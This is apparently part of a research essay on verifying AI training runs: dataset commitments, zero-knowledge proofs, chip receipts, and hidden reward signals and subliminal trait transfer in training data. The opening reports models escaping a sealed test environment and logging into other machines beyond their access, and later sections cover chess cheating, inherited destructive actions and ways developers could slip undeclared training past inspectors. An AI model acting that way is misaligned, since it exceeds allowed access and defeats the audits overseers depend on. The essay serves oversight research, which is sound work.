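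Anthropic's three cases and an OpenAI model's escape from a sealed environment all happened during evaluations of what the models could do. Live feedback in training may have shaped the models' dispositions beforehand, but a ban on live training would not have stopped a model with those dispositions from acting. OpenAI had also seen misconduct in internal use, and it replayed a small set of these incidents to test a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of the misconduct and missed only actions that OpenAI judged low-severity. In one of the missed cases, the model found that a computing resource had disappeared and began logging into other machines without good reason. It also tried and failed to log into machines that belonged to other employees.

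Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, whether or not the models were learning. It later required monitoring for evaluations as well as training. The monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce a safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case, as used in aviation, is an evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. They include reviewing training data by hand, penalising attempts to exploit a test, and hiding a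 model's reasoning from automated graders. The last measure addresses the worry in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* that rewards will make written reasoning untrustworthy.

By November, OpenAI had concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training should take place without live internet access. The model still acts, gets a score and learns from that feedback, but inside a sealed environment.

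Developers evidently regard reinforcement learning as a stage that needs special care, and they have reasons for this that don't depend on the theory that live feedback creates bad goals. A powerful model uses tools at this stage before anyone has much evidence about how it behaves, and a company can pause the stage without withdrawing a product. Anthropic resumed most of its reinforcement learning once it had better safeguards. OpenAI had restarted only some of its paused research work by 18 August, but it too planned to proceed once it had tested its safeguards. Both companies therefore seem to think the danger is manageable, but they have commercial reasons to think so, which makes their judgement weak evidence that it is.

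### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Predictability is the easiest to test. Researchers could train one agent offline and another live until both earn the same return. They could then show people the log and the reward and ask them to predict what each agent will do in new situations. If the offline agent proved just as hard to predict, the arguments from porby and Byrnes would give little reason to think training on fixed data is safer.

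An extension of Anthropic's experiment could separate the effects of live search from those of faulty scoring. Researchers would record every attempt and score from the 80 environments, then train a fresh copy of the starting model on that record alone. If the copy attacked simulated systems as often as the original, live feedback would matter mainly for discovering the exploits. Another copy could learn from human attempts at the same tasks, scored by the same faulty graders. If that copy behaved well, the result would be the strongest evidence yet for requiring human data.

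It is harder to settle whether the most capable systems need live reinforcement learning. One offline system that founded an original and successful company would refute Byrnes, but even many failures might only mean that the logs were too small. Detecting hidden goals is harder still, because an agent could have them and pass every behavioural test. Both sides would need better ways to inspect a network's internal workings.

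Some of the dispute is about values and politics rather than how models behave. Greenblatt asks how much usefulness we should give up for a given reduction in risk, and people who agree on every experimental result could still answer differently. Whether competition will wear down any restriction, as Gwern predicts, depends on what governments are willing to enforce.

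## What a committed dataset proves about a training run

A rule that developers must fix their training data in advance is only useful if outsiders can check compliance. Developers can easily publish a fingerprint of the data, which shows that the data existed by a certain date, but an inspector also needs evidence that the training run used that data and nothing else.

### A tree of four trips

Suppose the delivery robot's log holds only four trips, d₁ to d₄. The developer applies a hash function H, which turns any file into a short string, to each trip, and then hashes the results in pairs:

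h₁ = H(d₁), h₂ = H(d₂), h₃ = H(d₃), h₄ = H(d₄)
h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The sign ‖ means joining two strings end to end. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final string is its root. The developer publishes the root before training. It serves as the dataset's fingerprint because nobody can feasibly find a different set of trips with the same root.

Later, an inspector asks for proof that the third trip belongs to the dataset. The developer hands over d₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The inspector hashes d₃ to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with that, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, the inspector knows that d₃ was in the dataset without seeing the other three trips. The proof takes two extra strings for four trips and 30 for a billion, because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of items it can hold. To prove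 that a whole training batch belongs to the dataset, the developer does the same for each item.

A root for the data alone would leave the developer free to choose the starting model and the training procedure afterwards. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, would therefore have developers publish

H( H(specification) ‖ root of the data ‖ root of the initial weights )

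The specification describes one complete training step, including the network's layers, the arithmetic precision, the batch size and the random seed that shuffles the data. The developer keeps the specification private and publishes only its hash.

The initial weights matter because a run on fixed data could start from a model that had already learned by live trial and error. If developers publish roots for their weights, an inspector can check whether one run started from another's final weights. For a model trained from scratch, Choi and colleagues derive the starting weights from the data's hash, which also rules out a pretrained starting point.

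None of this shows who or what produced the four trips. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers trace a random sample of their data to its origin, for example by giving its position in a public dataset or providing the program that generated it. They caution that these origins could be compromised.

### Checking that the run used the data

A developer could publish a root and then train on something else. Under Choi and colleagues' protocol, the developer also gives the inspector the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The inspector can load one checkpoint, train it on the data claimed for the next segment, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Hardware noise prevents an exact match, so the inspector calculates

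‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / ½( ‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖ )

where W₀ and W₁ are the reported weights at the start and end of the segment, Ŵ is the result of the re-run, and ‖…‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. If the weights moved about 10 units during the segment and the re-run ended 0.1 units from the reported checkpoint, the error is about 1 per cent. The inspector accepts the segment if the error is below a chosen threshold.

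Re-running everything would take as much compute as the original training, and re-running a sample can miss a false report. If 5 of 100 segments are falsely reported, an inspector who re-runs 10 at random has a 58 per cent chance of missing all 5. Choi and colleagues therefore add a test that needs less compute, which an inspector can apply to every segment.

The test relies on short-term memorisation. Just after a language model trains on a text, it predicts that text slightly better than similar text it hasn't seen. For an item d and a checkpoint W, the measure is

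M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

where a higher loss means worse prediction. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of each segment of the data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on it, and then faded. They found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes up to 1 billion parameters. The pattern was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training.

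To test a segment, the inspector can take 100 items from it and count how many show a larger jump in M than the median item in the whole dataset. If the model hadn't just trained on that segment, about 50 would, and a count of 70 or more would occur by chance about once in 25,000 tests.

The full set of low-compute checks requires calculating the loss on four samples, each about 1 per cent the size of the training data. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same item, so the checks use 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3 per cent, of the original training computation, not counting any re-running.

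The method worked well against developers who claim to have used more data than they did, distinguishing honest segments from ones that left out as little as 5 per cent of the claimed data. But a rule about fixed data is mainly meant to prevent undeclared additions, and an inspector can't test for memorisation of undisclosed items. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the memorisation test showed nothing unusual even when a segment contained 50 per cent more data than reported. The extra data did make the weights move suspiciously far, as did adding 5 per cent computer code to a model's web-text training data.

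Smaller additions can escape both tests. This is a serious limitation because *School of Reward Hacks* changed models' behaviour with just over 1,000 examples. Choi and colleagues present their tests as a first proposal, without provable guarantees.

### The zero-knowledge proposal

Choi and colleagues' inspector has to see the developer's data and weights, which many companies and governments would refuse to share. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose using such proofs in three stages.

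1. After the developer publishes the commitment, an auditor picks random positions in the dataset. The developer runs one training step on those items from the committed weights and proves that the step followed the specification.
2. During training, the developer publishes Merkle roots of intermediate results at every step. A separate device records the traffic between machines, so that the auditor has evidence the developer didn't produce.
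3. The auditor picks steps and individual numbers at random, and the developer proves that each number follows from the committed data and weights.

If 1 per cent of the numbers in an intermediate result deviated, checking 4,605 of them at random would almost certainly expose the deviation, since the chance of missing it is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

This design should also be better at finding undeclared data. If a run uses α times as much data as the developer committed, a randomly chosen training input has a 1/α chance of being in the tree. The chance of catching the developer with Q checks is then

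1 − α^(−Q)

Small additions to the data take many more checks to find than large ones. To have a more than 99 per cent chance of catching undeclared data, an auditor would need seven checks if the data had been doubled, 49 if it had grown by 10 per cent, and about 46,000 if only one input in 10,000 were undeclared.

Nobody has built the system. The authors estimate a training overhead of about 2 to 10 per cent for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and they think a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. Most of the overhead comes from making the chips produce identical results every time. The authors measured that part at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent on a 7-billion-parameter model running on eight chips, and estimated the rest.

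The timetable also depends on a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation of how each weight should change) for a full language model, using the arithmetic that chips actually perform. Nobody has demonstrated such a proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this their highest-risk milestone and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

The proposal covers only dense pretraining, in which a model learns by prediction and uses all its weights for every token. Developers already do this on largely fixed data, so the first version would be least useful for the kinds of training that most need a rule about live learning. The proposal lists reinforcement learning after pretraining as one of 13 open problems and includes DPO in that problem, even though DPO can run entirely on recorded preference pairs.

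A developer could also commit to claims before the run, such as a limit on total computation or the absence of a reinforcement learning phase. Each later proof would check that the claim still held. A tool-only rule could use such a claim directly, but regulators would first have to define reinforcement learning precisely enough for a program to recognise it.

### Why fresh experience conflicts with prior commitment

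In Choi and colleagues' protocol, the order of the training data depends on a hash of the whole dataset. If the delivery robot learns live, its 101st trip depends on what it learned from the first 100, so that trip doesn't exist when the developer has to calculate the hash. A shuffle also can't move the trip ahead of the ones that led to it. Baker and colleagues therefore describe online learning as incompatible with a randomised data order. They suggest auditors might instead check that the new data was not generated in a way that would help a developer falsify the record.

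Training in rounds mostly avoids the conflict. Choi and colleagues would calculate a new seed for each new dataset. This works if the dataset is too large for anyone to search through its possible orders. Ten trips have about 3.6 million orders, which a computer could search, but 100 trips have about 10¹⁵⁸. The weekly rounds of 192 trips in the earlier example are presumably large enough. An auditor could confirm that each week's data existed before that week's training, while the robot kept learning from its own experience.

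Even live reinforcement learning might eventually be compatible with prior commitment. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that developers make it verifiable by committing to the starting policy, the random seeds used to generate attempts, and the rule that scores them. The policy and the seed would then determine each attempt, so the auditor could check it. The researchers recommend starting with mathematics and programming, where a fixed rule can score the answers.

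If this works, the developer's commitment would determine every attempt and reward before the run began, even though the model would learn from the results of its own attempts. A requirement to commit everything in advance would then allow learning by doing, and would exclude only learning from things the computer can't reproduce, such as traffic or the reactions of real customers.

### Source data, training batches and the loss

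A developer can commit to the source data or to every training batch. If the developer commits to the source data, all outside data must exist before the run, but the training program may use it to generate more. Baker and colleagues point out that a chip cluster can produce synthetic data internally, so monitoring what enters the cluster doesn't reveal everything the model trains on. If the developer commits to every batch, each example used to update the weights must be in the published tree. Dreamer 4 could satisfy only the first requirement because it trains on imagined rollouts.

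Even a full list of batches doesn't reveal what the model learns from them. Take one record from the three-episode log, in which an agent at A goes left, receives no reward and arrives at B. A behavioural clone uses this record to minimise

− log π(left | A)

while a value learner uses it to minimise

( 0 + max over a of Q(B, a) − Q(A, left) )²

Reinforcement learning and other kinds of training could use identical batches of data. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that training code has the structure of gradient descent, in which each update adds a simple function of the gradients to the weights, but they note that common reinforcement learning algorithms use the same structure. To tell which kind of learning took place, an inspector therefore has to examine the loss function, which training minimises.

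Committing to a loss function prevents the developer from changing it later but does not limit which one the developer chooses. Under the zero-knowledge proposal, the specification would also stay private, so the auditor would need a separate proof about the loss. A regulator would have to decide which losses to allow.

The table compares three rules. The strictest allows only losses that train a model to predict logged actions. The comparison is based on how the methods work rather than on any study's findings.

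| Method | Source data committed | Every batch committed | Every batch committed, and only prediction of logged actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Return-conditioned imitation | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Offline value learning | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |
| Preference optimisation on recorded pairs | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |
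| Imagined rollouts | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Later live fine-tuning | Only in rounds, with a new commitment each time | Only in rounds, with a new commitment each time | Only in rounds, and only by imitation |

Offline value learning passes the second rule because its records are fixed, although the network calculates new target values from them throughout training. A rule that also required developers to commit to the targets would exclude it. Preference optimisation on recorded pairs passes the second rule too, but Agentic-DPO fails it because its rejected actions are newly generated.

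The strictest rule still allows both return-conditioned imitation and cloning of just the highest-scoring episodes, since both methods predict logged actions. To exclude them, a regulator would have to restrict which scores the data includes and how episodes are selected, which requires inspecting the dataset.

Splitting the work into several runs also weakens the second rule. A developer could generate imagined rollouts in one run, save them, and commit to them as the dataset for the next. The policy would then train on slightly outdated episodes, but Lanchantin and colleagues' results with occasional updates suggest that this might reduce performance only slightly. To prevent this, a batch-level rule would need to cover where each dataset came from.

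### Records from the chips

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that issues signed receipts for the chip's work. The receipts could include hashes of the data used, and analyzing the receipts might in principle show whether a model was trained with reinforcement learning.

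Petrie and colleagues doubt that this fact would be very useful on its own. They hope future research will explain how a model's safety depends on its training methods, which would make such records more informative. Their doubt seems justified, because a model trained to seek high scores by return-weighted imitation could still be recorded as having had "no reinforcement learning".

Hardware records might be more useful for finding undeclared runs. A commitment covers only one run, so a developer could show that run to an inspector and then fine-tune the resulting model live elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues suggest adding up the receipts for all declared work and comparing the total with the data centre's capacity. A thousand chips running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours. If declared work accounts for 99 per cent of them, 7,200 chip-hours remain unexplained.

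Baker and colleagues' methods may miss a short phase of live training, because they were designed to oversee the use of thousands of chips over several months. Jose and Stastny's models learned to cheat in 24 small updates. Baker and colleagues also list a check that would help, which is to require a declared training history for any model in large-scale use. An inspector could compare the root of the deployed model's weights with the root recorded at the end of the committed run. Even brief fine-tuning would change the weights, so the roots would not match.

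## Finding reinforcement learning signals in a committed dataset

Even if the cryptography works and an inspector can read every record a developer committed, the inspector still has to judge whether training on those records amounts to reinforcement learning. Sometimes the file format is enough to raise the question.

| What the file contains | Training method that could use it | Ordinary source of the same thing |
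|---|---|---|
| A number after each action | Offline value learning | Prices, sensor readings, exam marks |
| A total score above the first action | Return-conditioned imitation | Chess files, which list the result above the moves |
| Two answers to one prompt, one marked as better | Preference optimisation | A draft and its edited version |
| A weight on each record | Weighted imitation | Survey data corrected for over-represented groups |
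| Only successful episodes | Filtered cloning | Textbooks of worked solutions |

The position of a score also affects what the model learns. A score placed before an episode's actions can guide them, as in a Decision Transformer, whereas a score placed after them mainly teaches the model to predict scores.

Developers often train only on successful episodes. *CUA-Master* (2026) fine-tunes a computer-using agent in rounds. Each round starts again from the same base model and uses all the episodes collected so far that passed a check. If earlier versions of the agent produced some of those episodes, their experience would reach the final model through the data, and an inspector who confirmed only that the last run began from an approved base model would miss this. After these rounds, the developers add live reinforcement learning to get past a plateau in performance.

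### Selection as policy improvement

A dataset can carry a reward signal even if it contains no scores. Suppose the delivery robot's operators made 100 trips, 20 by the river road and 80 by the ring road. On the river road, 8 trips took 12 minutes and 12 took 16. On the ring road, 2 took 12 minutes and 78 took 18. The company keeps the fastest tenth, the ten 12-minute trips, and deletes the rest. The committed file lists only positions and turns.

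Eight of those ten trips used the river road, so a clone trained on them will take it 80 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the operators. If each road stays as fast as before, the average trip falls from 17.2 minutes to 15.1. If the company then records 100 trips by the clone and again keeps the fastest tenth, about 98 per cent of those will use the river road. Each round of plain imitation is a step of policy improvement because it moves the policy towards higher return.

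*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives the general form. Cloning the episodes that survive a filter means maximising

Σ μ(τ) · R(τ) · log π(τ)

where μ(τ) is the share of the original log made up by episode τ, π(τ) is the probability that the new policy produces it, and R(τ) is 1 for a kept episode and 0 for a discarded one. The update to the weights follows the gradient

Σ μ(τ) · R(τ) · ∇ log π(τ)

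If the model being trained also produced the log, its policy π initially equals the logging policy μ. The first update is then exactly what reinforcement learning would make with R as the reward. Later updates only approximate reinforcement learning, because the policy has changed since it produced the log. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about language models that learn from their own correct answers.

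An inspector can often tell that someone selected the episodes. If agents of this kind complete half their tasks, 20 successes in a row would occur by chance about once in a million. It is harder to tell what the developer selected for. The ten trips could also have come from a filter that removed long files, and only the 90 deleted trips could rule that out. A rule could therefore require developers to commit the raw log and the filter as well as the final dataset.

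Selection can also transmit traits that nobody could find by reading the records. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) tested an existing method that selects preference pairs that agree with a hidden instruction. The method selected 25,000 pairs from a public set of 740,000, using instructions to flatter the user or to be malicious. Five models trained on the selected pairs all showed more of the intended trait than models trained on random pairs, and four of the five were unrelated to the model that made the selection.

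### When the evidence is in the loss function

Some methods compute rewards from a log that contains none. AgentBrew's raw episodes contain tool calls and replies but no reward field. Lyu and colleagues calculate the credit for each step afterwards and use it as a weight in the loss. Goal-conditioned learning also computes its rewards from an unscored log.

An inspector who saw only the raw file would mistake either dataset for ordinary records of work. The evidence of reinforcement learning is in the training code and, for AgentBrew, also in the second model that supplies the credits. An inspector could also wrongly infer reinforcement learning from a reward column that the loss never uses.

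### Data written by trained agents

A reward signal can also influence a dataset through the policies that generated it. *Physical AI* describes RLDG, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a separate robot policy for each task, then fine-tunes a general model on recordings of those policies performing their tasks. The fine-tuning is supervised learning, and its dataset contains only situations and actions.

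Research on subliminal learning casts doubt on whether removing bad behaviour from such recordings before training is an adequate remedy. Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a teacher model a trait, for example with a system prompt that said it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers and asked it about its favourite animal. The student had acquired the teacher's preference, although the data had nothing to do with animals.

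The effect appeared when student and teacher came from the same base model, but not when a GPT-4.1 teacher wrote numbers for a Qwen student. A plausible reason is that copying any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. If the two began with the same weights, the student would also pick up behaviour that never appears in the text.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) repeated the experiment with teachers that loved or hated a trait. Students named the owl as their favourite 9 per cent of the time when the teacher loved owls and 0 per cent when it hated them. For crimson, the rates were 65 and 3 per cent. The students therefore learned the teacher's attitude as well as its topic, though the strength of the effect varied widely.

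More complex traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess environment in which a model can win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the board. They made a teacher cheat by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which they found through a search that rewarded wins and more serious cheating. The teacher then wrote 100,000 number sequences. Students trained on these sequences cheated in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model and at most 7.3 per cent for students of teachers with no vector or a random one. The fixed dataset therefore transmitted behaviour that a live search for reward had produced.

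Besides learning from the text, those students matched the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. A committed dataset would have to include those probabilities, where an inspector could see them. Text alone is a weaker channel. Dubiński and colleagues trained another teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students that matched its probabilities did this 23.5 per cent of the time. A student that saw only sampled numbers needed 50 times as many examples and peaked at 17.0 per cent before falling to 8.5. But ordinary text was enough to improve an existing skill. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student from another model family did not improve with the same kind of data.

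### Subliminal transfer in agents

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, ran the test closest to a tool-using agent's case. They fine-tuned a teacher model on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right answer. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for tasks that gave no reason to delete anything, and software discarded every plan that contained a destructive word or tool. They trained a student model on the remaining plans and tested it on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account with unusual login activity.

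One control student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the original 150 tasks, with each deletion changed to a reversible action. The figures are percentages for models based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Destructive action first, on paper | Destructive action first, with working tools | Episodes that destroyed something |
|---|---|---|---|
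| Original model | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

The first column overstates the effect, because training on any teacher's short plans made students commit to an action immediately. With working tools, the controls could investigate first and stayed close to the original model, but the deleting teacher's student did not. Results varied widely between training runs, from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent on the first measure. The students mostly obeyed when a task explicitly forbade destruction. In a more realistic test with shell commands, the effect was too small to distinguish from noise.

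Dang and colleagues also had a language model check the filtered plans for any hint of deletion. It removed 1 of the 1,200 plans, and students trained on the rest were no safer. A simple classifier based on word counts could tell the deleting teacher's plans from the original model's without error, mostly from formatting words such as "use" and "tool". But the harmless control teachers wrote in the same style, so such a classifier would show that a fine-tuned model had written the plans, but not what that model had learned.

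The trait may lie in the dataset as a whole rather than in any single record, so inspecting records one by one could miss it. The filter removed between 39 and 84 per cent of the teacher's plans, and the pattern of which tasks survived could carry information. This can't be the whole explanation, since larger models lost little data to the filter and the trait still passed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) has firmer evidence. It replaced the teacher's number sequences with artificial ones that kept only how often certain numbers occurred, and these retained 92 per cent of the effect in one test and 40 per cent in another.

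Testing the student for the teacher's known faults may not be enough either. In experiments with 30 favourite colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire a trait related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than it acquires the teacher's own trait.

### Recovering a hidden trait before training

Hu and colleagues developed a method that examines the dataset before anyone trains a student on it. If a system prompt gave the teacher its trait, the average loss of the base model on the data, when run with a candidate prompt s, is

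constant + KL( outputs under the teacher's prompt ‖ outputs under s )

The divergence is zero only when s produces the same outputs as the teacher's prompt, so searching for the prompt that best predicts the data should recover the teacher's instruction. On the number sequences, the loss was 0.523 with no prompt and 0.410 with the teacher's prompt. The method found prompts with an average loss of 0.437, and 18 of the 20 named the right animal, compared with 7 for the earlier method it builds on and none for the seven other search methods tested.

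The method also worked on sequences mixed with unrelated numbers, as long as enough of the sequences remained to change a student's behaviour. It even worked on data that had left one student unchanged, and training that student in a different way then brought out the trait. A student that stays harmless after training is therefore weak evidence that the dataset is harmless. As a control, the method was run on randomly chosen preference pairs, where it almost always returned bland prompts that suggested no particular trait.

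The method was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a vector in its activations instead of a prompt. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights and leaves no prompt to recover, so the vector case is probably closer to what an inspector would face. The tests used number sequences and preference pairs, not agent episodes.

### Identifying the teacher

An inspector might settle for knowing which model wrote the data, since its developer may have disclosed how it was trained. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, test whether a finished model learned from a particular teacher. For each candidate, they calculate

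starting model's loss on the candidate's answers − finished model's loss on the same answers

Suppose training cut the loss on teacher A's answers from 1.3 to 0.9 and on teacher B's from 1.2 to 1.1, giving scores of 0.4 and 0.1. If the gap of 0.3 clearly exceeds a threshold set on models of known origin, and a second set of questions gives the same result, the test identifies A as the teacher. The method requires the model's weights from before training, which are already fixed if the developer committed them.

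When the researchers knew that one of the candidates was the teacher, the method always identified the right one, both for 19 models they had distilled themselves and for seven public ones. Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher is harder. The false calls below are cases in which the researchers removed the true teacher from the list and the test identified another candidate as the teacher.

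| Models | Teacher detected | False calls |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled for the study, teacher represented in calibration | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Distilled for the study, teacher new to the test | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Nearly all the misses involved one teacher that doesn't write out its reasoning. The test detected this teacher in only one of seven students. When the researchers hid DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, they could no longer identify it as the teacher. The experiments covered mathematics and code, with a single teacher in the last stage of training.

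Tests of individual records can be much less accurate. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) examines ways to detect whether a developer used a given question for distillation. Two simple methods, both based on how well the model predicts text, wrongly flagged 88 and 98 per cent of unused questions. The paper reports that its own method does better.

The teacher's developer can help by putting a statistical watermark in everything the model writes. The advantage is that an inspector can choose the false-alarm rate. *Watermark Basins* (2026) sets its threshold to wrongly flag 5 per cent, or any other chosen share, of models never exposed to the watermark, and finds that the actual rates match the chosen ones.

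A small trial can miss a high rate of false detections. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) found none among ten clean models, but notes that a true rate as high as 26 per cent would still produce that result about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The rate for a particular watermark can also be much higher than the average, and one of the paper's secret keys flagged 18 of 30 clean models.

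### Tests on agent episodes

Agents have recognisable habits. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) trained a classifier on the actions of web-browsing agents, and it reliably told known agents apart on research and shopping tasks. Detecting an agent the classifier had never seen was much harder. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detection scores were only somewhere above 0.6 for most agents, and for one agent they fell below 0.5 on three of the four datasets. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) identified the model behind a conversation 98 per cent of the time when choosing from a known set.

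These results would help an inspector who suspects that a public model generated the data and has samples of that model's output. The tests are weakest in the case that matters most for a rule about committed data, where a company trains an unreleased agent by live trial and error so that it can write a dataset.

*Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) introduces a watermark that adds extra actions to a dataset, so that a model trained on it will later repeat them when a trigger appears. Agent datasets often have only 1,000 to 2,000 episodes, too few for older kinds of watermark. The method is meant to let a dataset's creators trace who used it, but it only works if they marked the data beforehand. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that evaluations of such marks haven't directly tested whether an outsider who studies enough episodes could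 forge one. A forged mark would make an innocent party look like the source.

A reliable record of where the data came from would answer the question more directly than any of these tests. It would show which model wrote each episode, how that model was trained and which episodes the developer discarded. Dang and colleagues argue that distillation history should be part of the safety case for any deployed agent. An inspector could then use statistical tests to check the developer's account instead of reconstructing that history from the data.

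### Tracing behaviour back to examples

If a finished model misbehaves, an inspector can search its training data for the cause. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) did this with OLMo 2 7B, an open model that complied with some harmful requests when a distracting instruction followed them. The researchers ranked all 378,341 preference pairs from one stage of its training by how much each seemed to contribute to this behaviour. They changed the dataset according to the ranking, retrained the model and measured the behaviour again. Ranking the pairs cost about $30 with their method, $320 with a gradient-based method and $500 with a language model as judge.

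Retraining is the important step because a real dataset has no list of the examples that caused a behaviour to check a ranking against. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) therefore scores its method on bad examples that the researchers planted, which are probably easier to find than a weak tendency spread over a whole dataset, as in subliminal learning. The inspector must also know which behaviour to look for. Neither experiment traced an agent's actions back to logged episodes.

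### Ordinary records with scores in them

The signs in the table at the start of this section are common in human records. Shops keep customer ratings, schools keep marks, and software projects record which changes their maintainers accepted. Even a library contains filtered data, because publishers select manuscripts. A rule that treated every such sign as reinforcement learning would exclude most of the data developers use for harmless tools.

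Routine quality control can also supply a reward signal. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a Korean language model, describes how the developers filter data for the supervised stage. They check whether software can verify the final answers to reasoning problems, and they use a language model to score other examples for helpfulness and safety and drop the low scorers. They treat this filtering as preparation for later reinforcement learning, but the safety score is also a reward in the sense of the formula above, with R equal to 1 for the examples they keep.

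Even a good test for reinforcement learning signals would produce many false alarms if few datasets contained them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 committed datasets include text from agents trained by live reinforcement learning, and an inspector's test has the error rates that Rawat and colleagues found for unfamiliar teachers. It would flag about 34 of the 50 and about 250 of the other 950, so only 12 per cent of its alarms would be correct. If the false-alarm rate were 5 per cent, 42 per cent would be correct. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) tested its method on equal numbers of marked and unmarked models, but warns that real cases may not be so evenly balanced.

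Some of these alarms aren't clearly false. A model trained to continue chess files can learn to play like a winner when a user enters a win as the result, even if the archive's owners only wanted to record games. *AlphaStar Unplugged* first trained a model to imitate the play in all its human StarCraft games, then continued training on games by top-tier players alone. This is an ordinary way to use good examples, but it also selects data by success. A regulator could allow such selection among human records and forbid it among records of AI agents, which would at least stop a developer from repeating the step on a model's own output. But the inspector would then have to know whether a human or an AI produced each episode, and the existing tests can't reliably determine that from the data.
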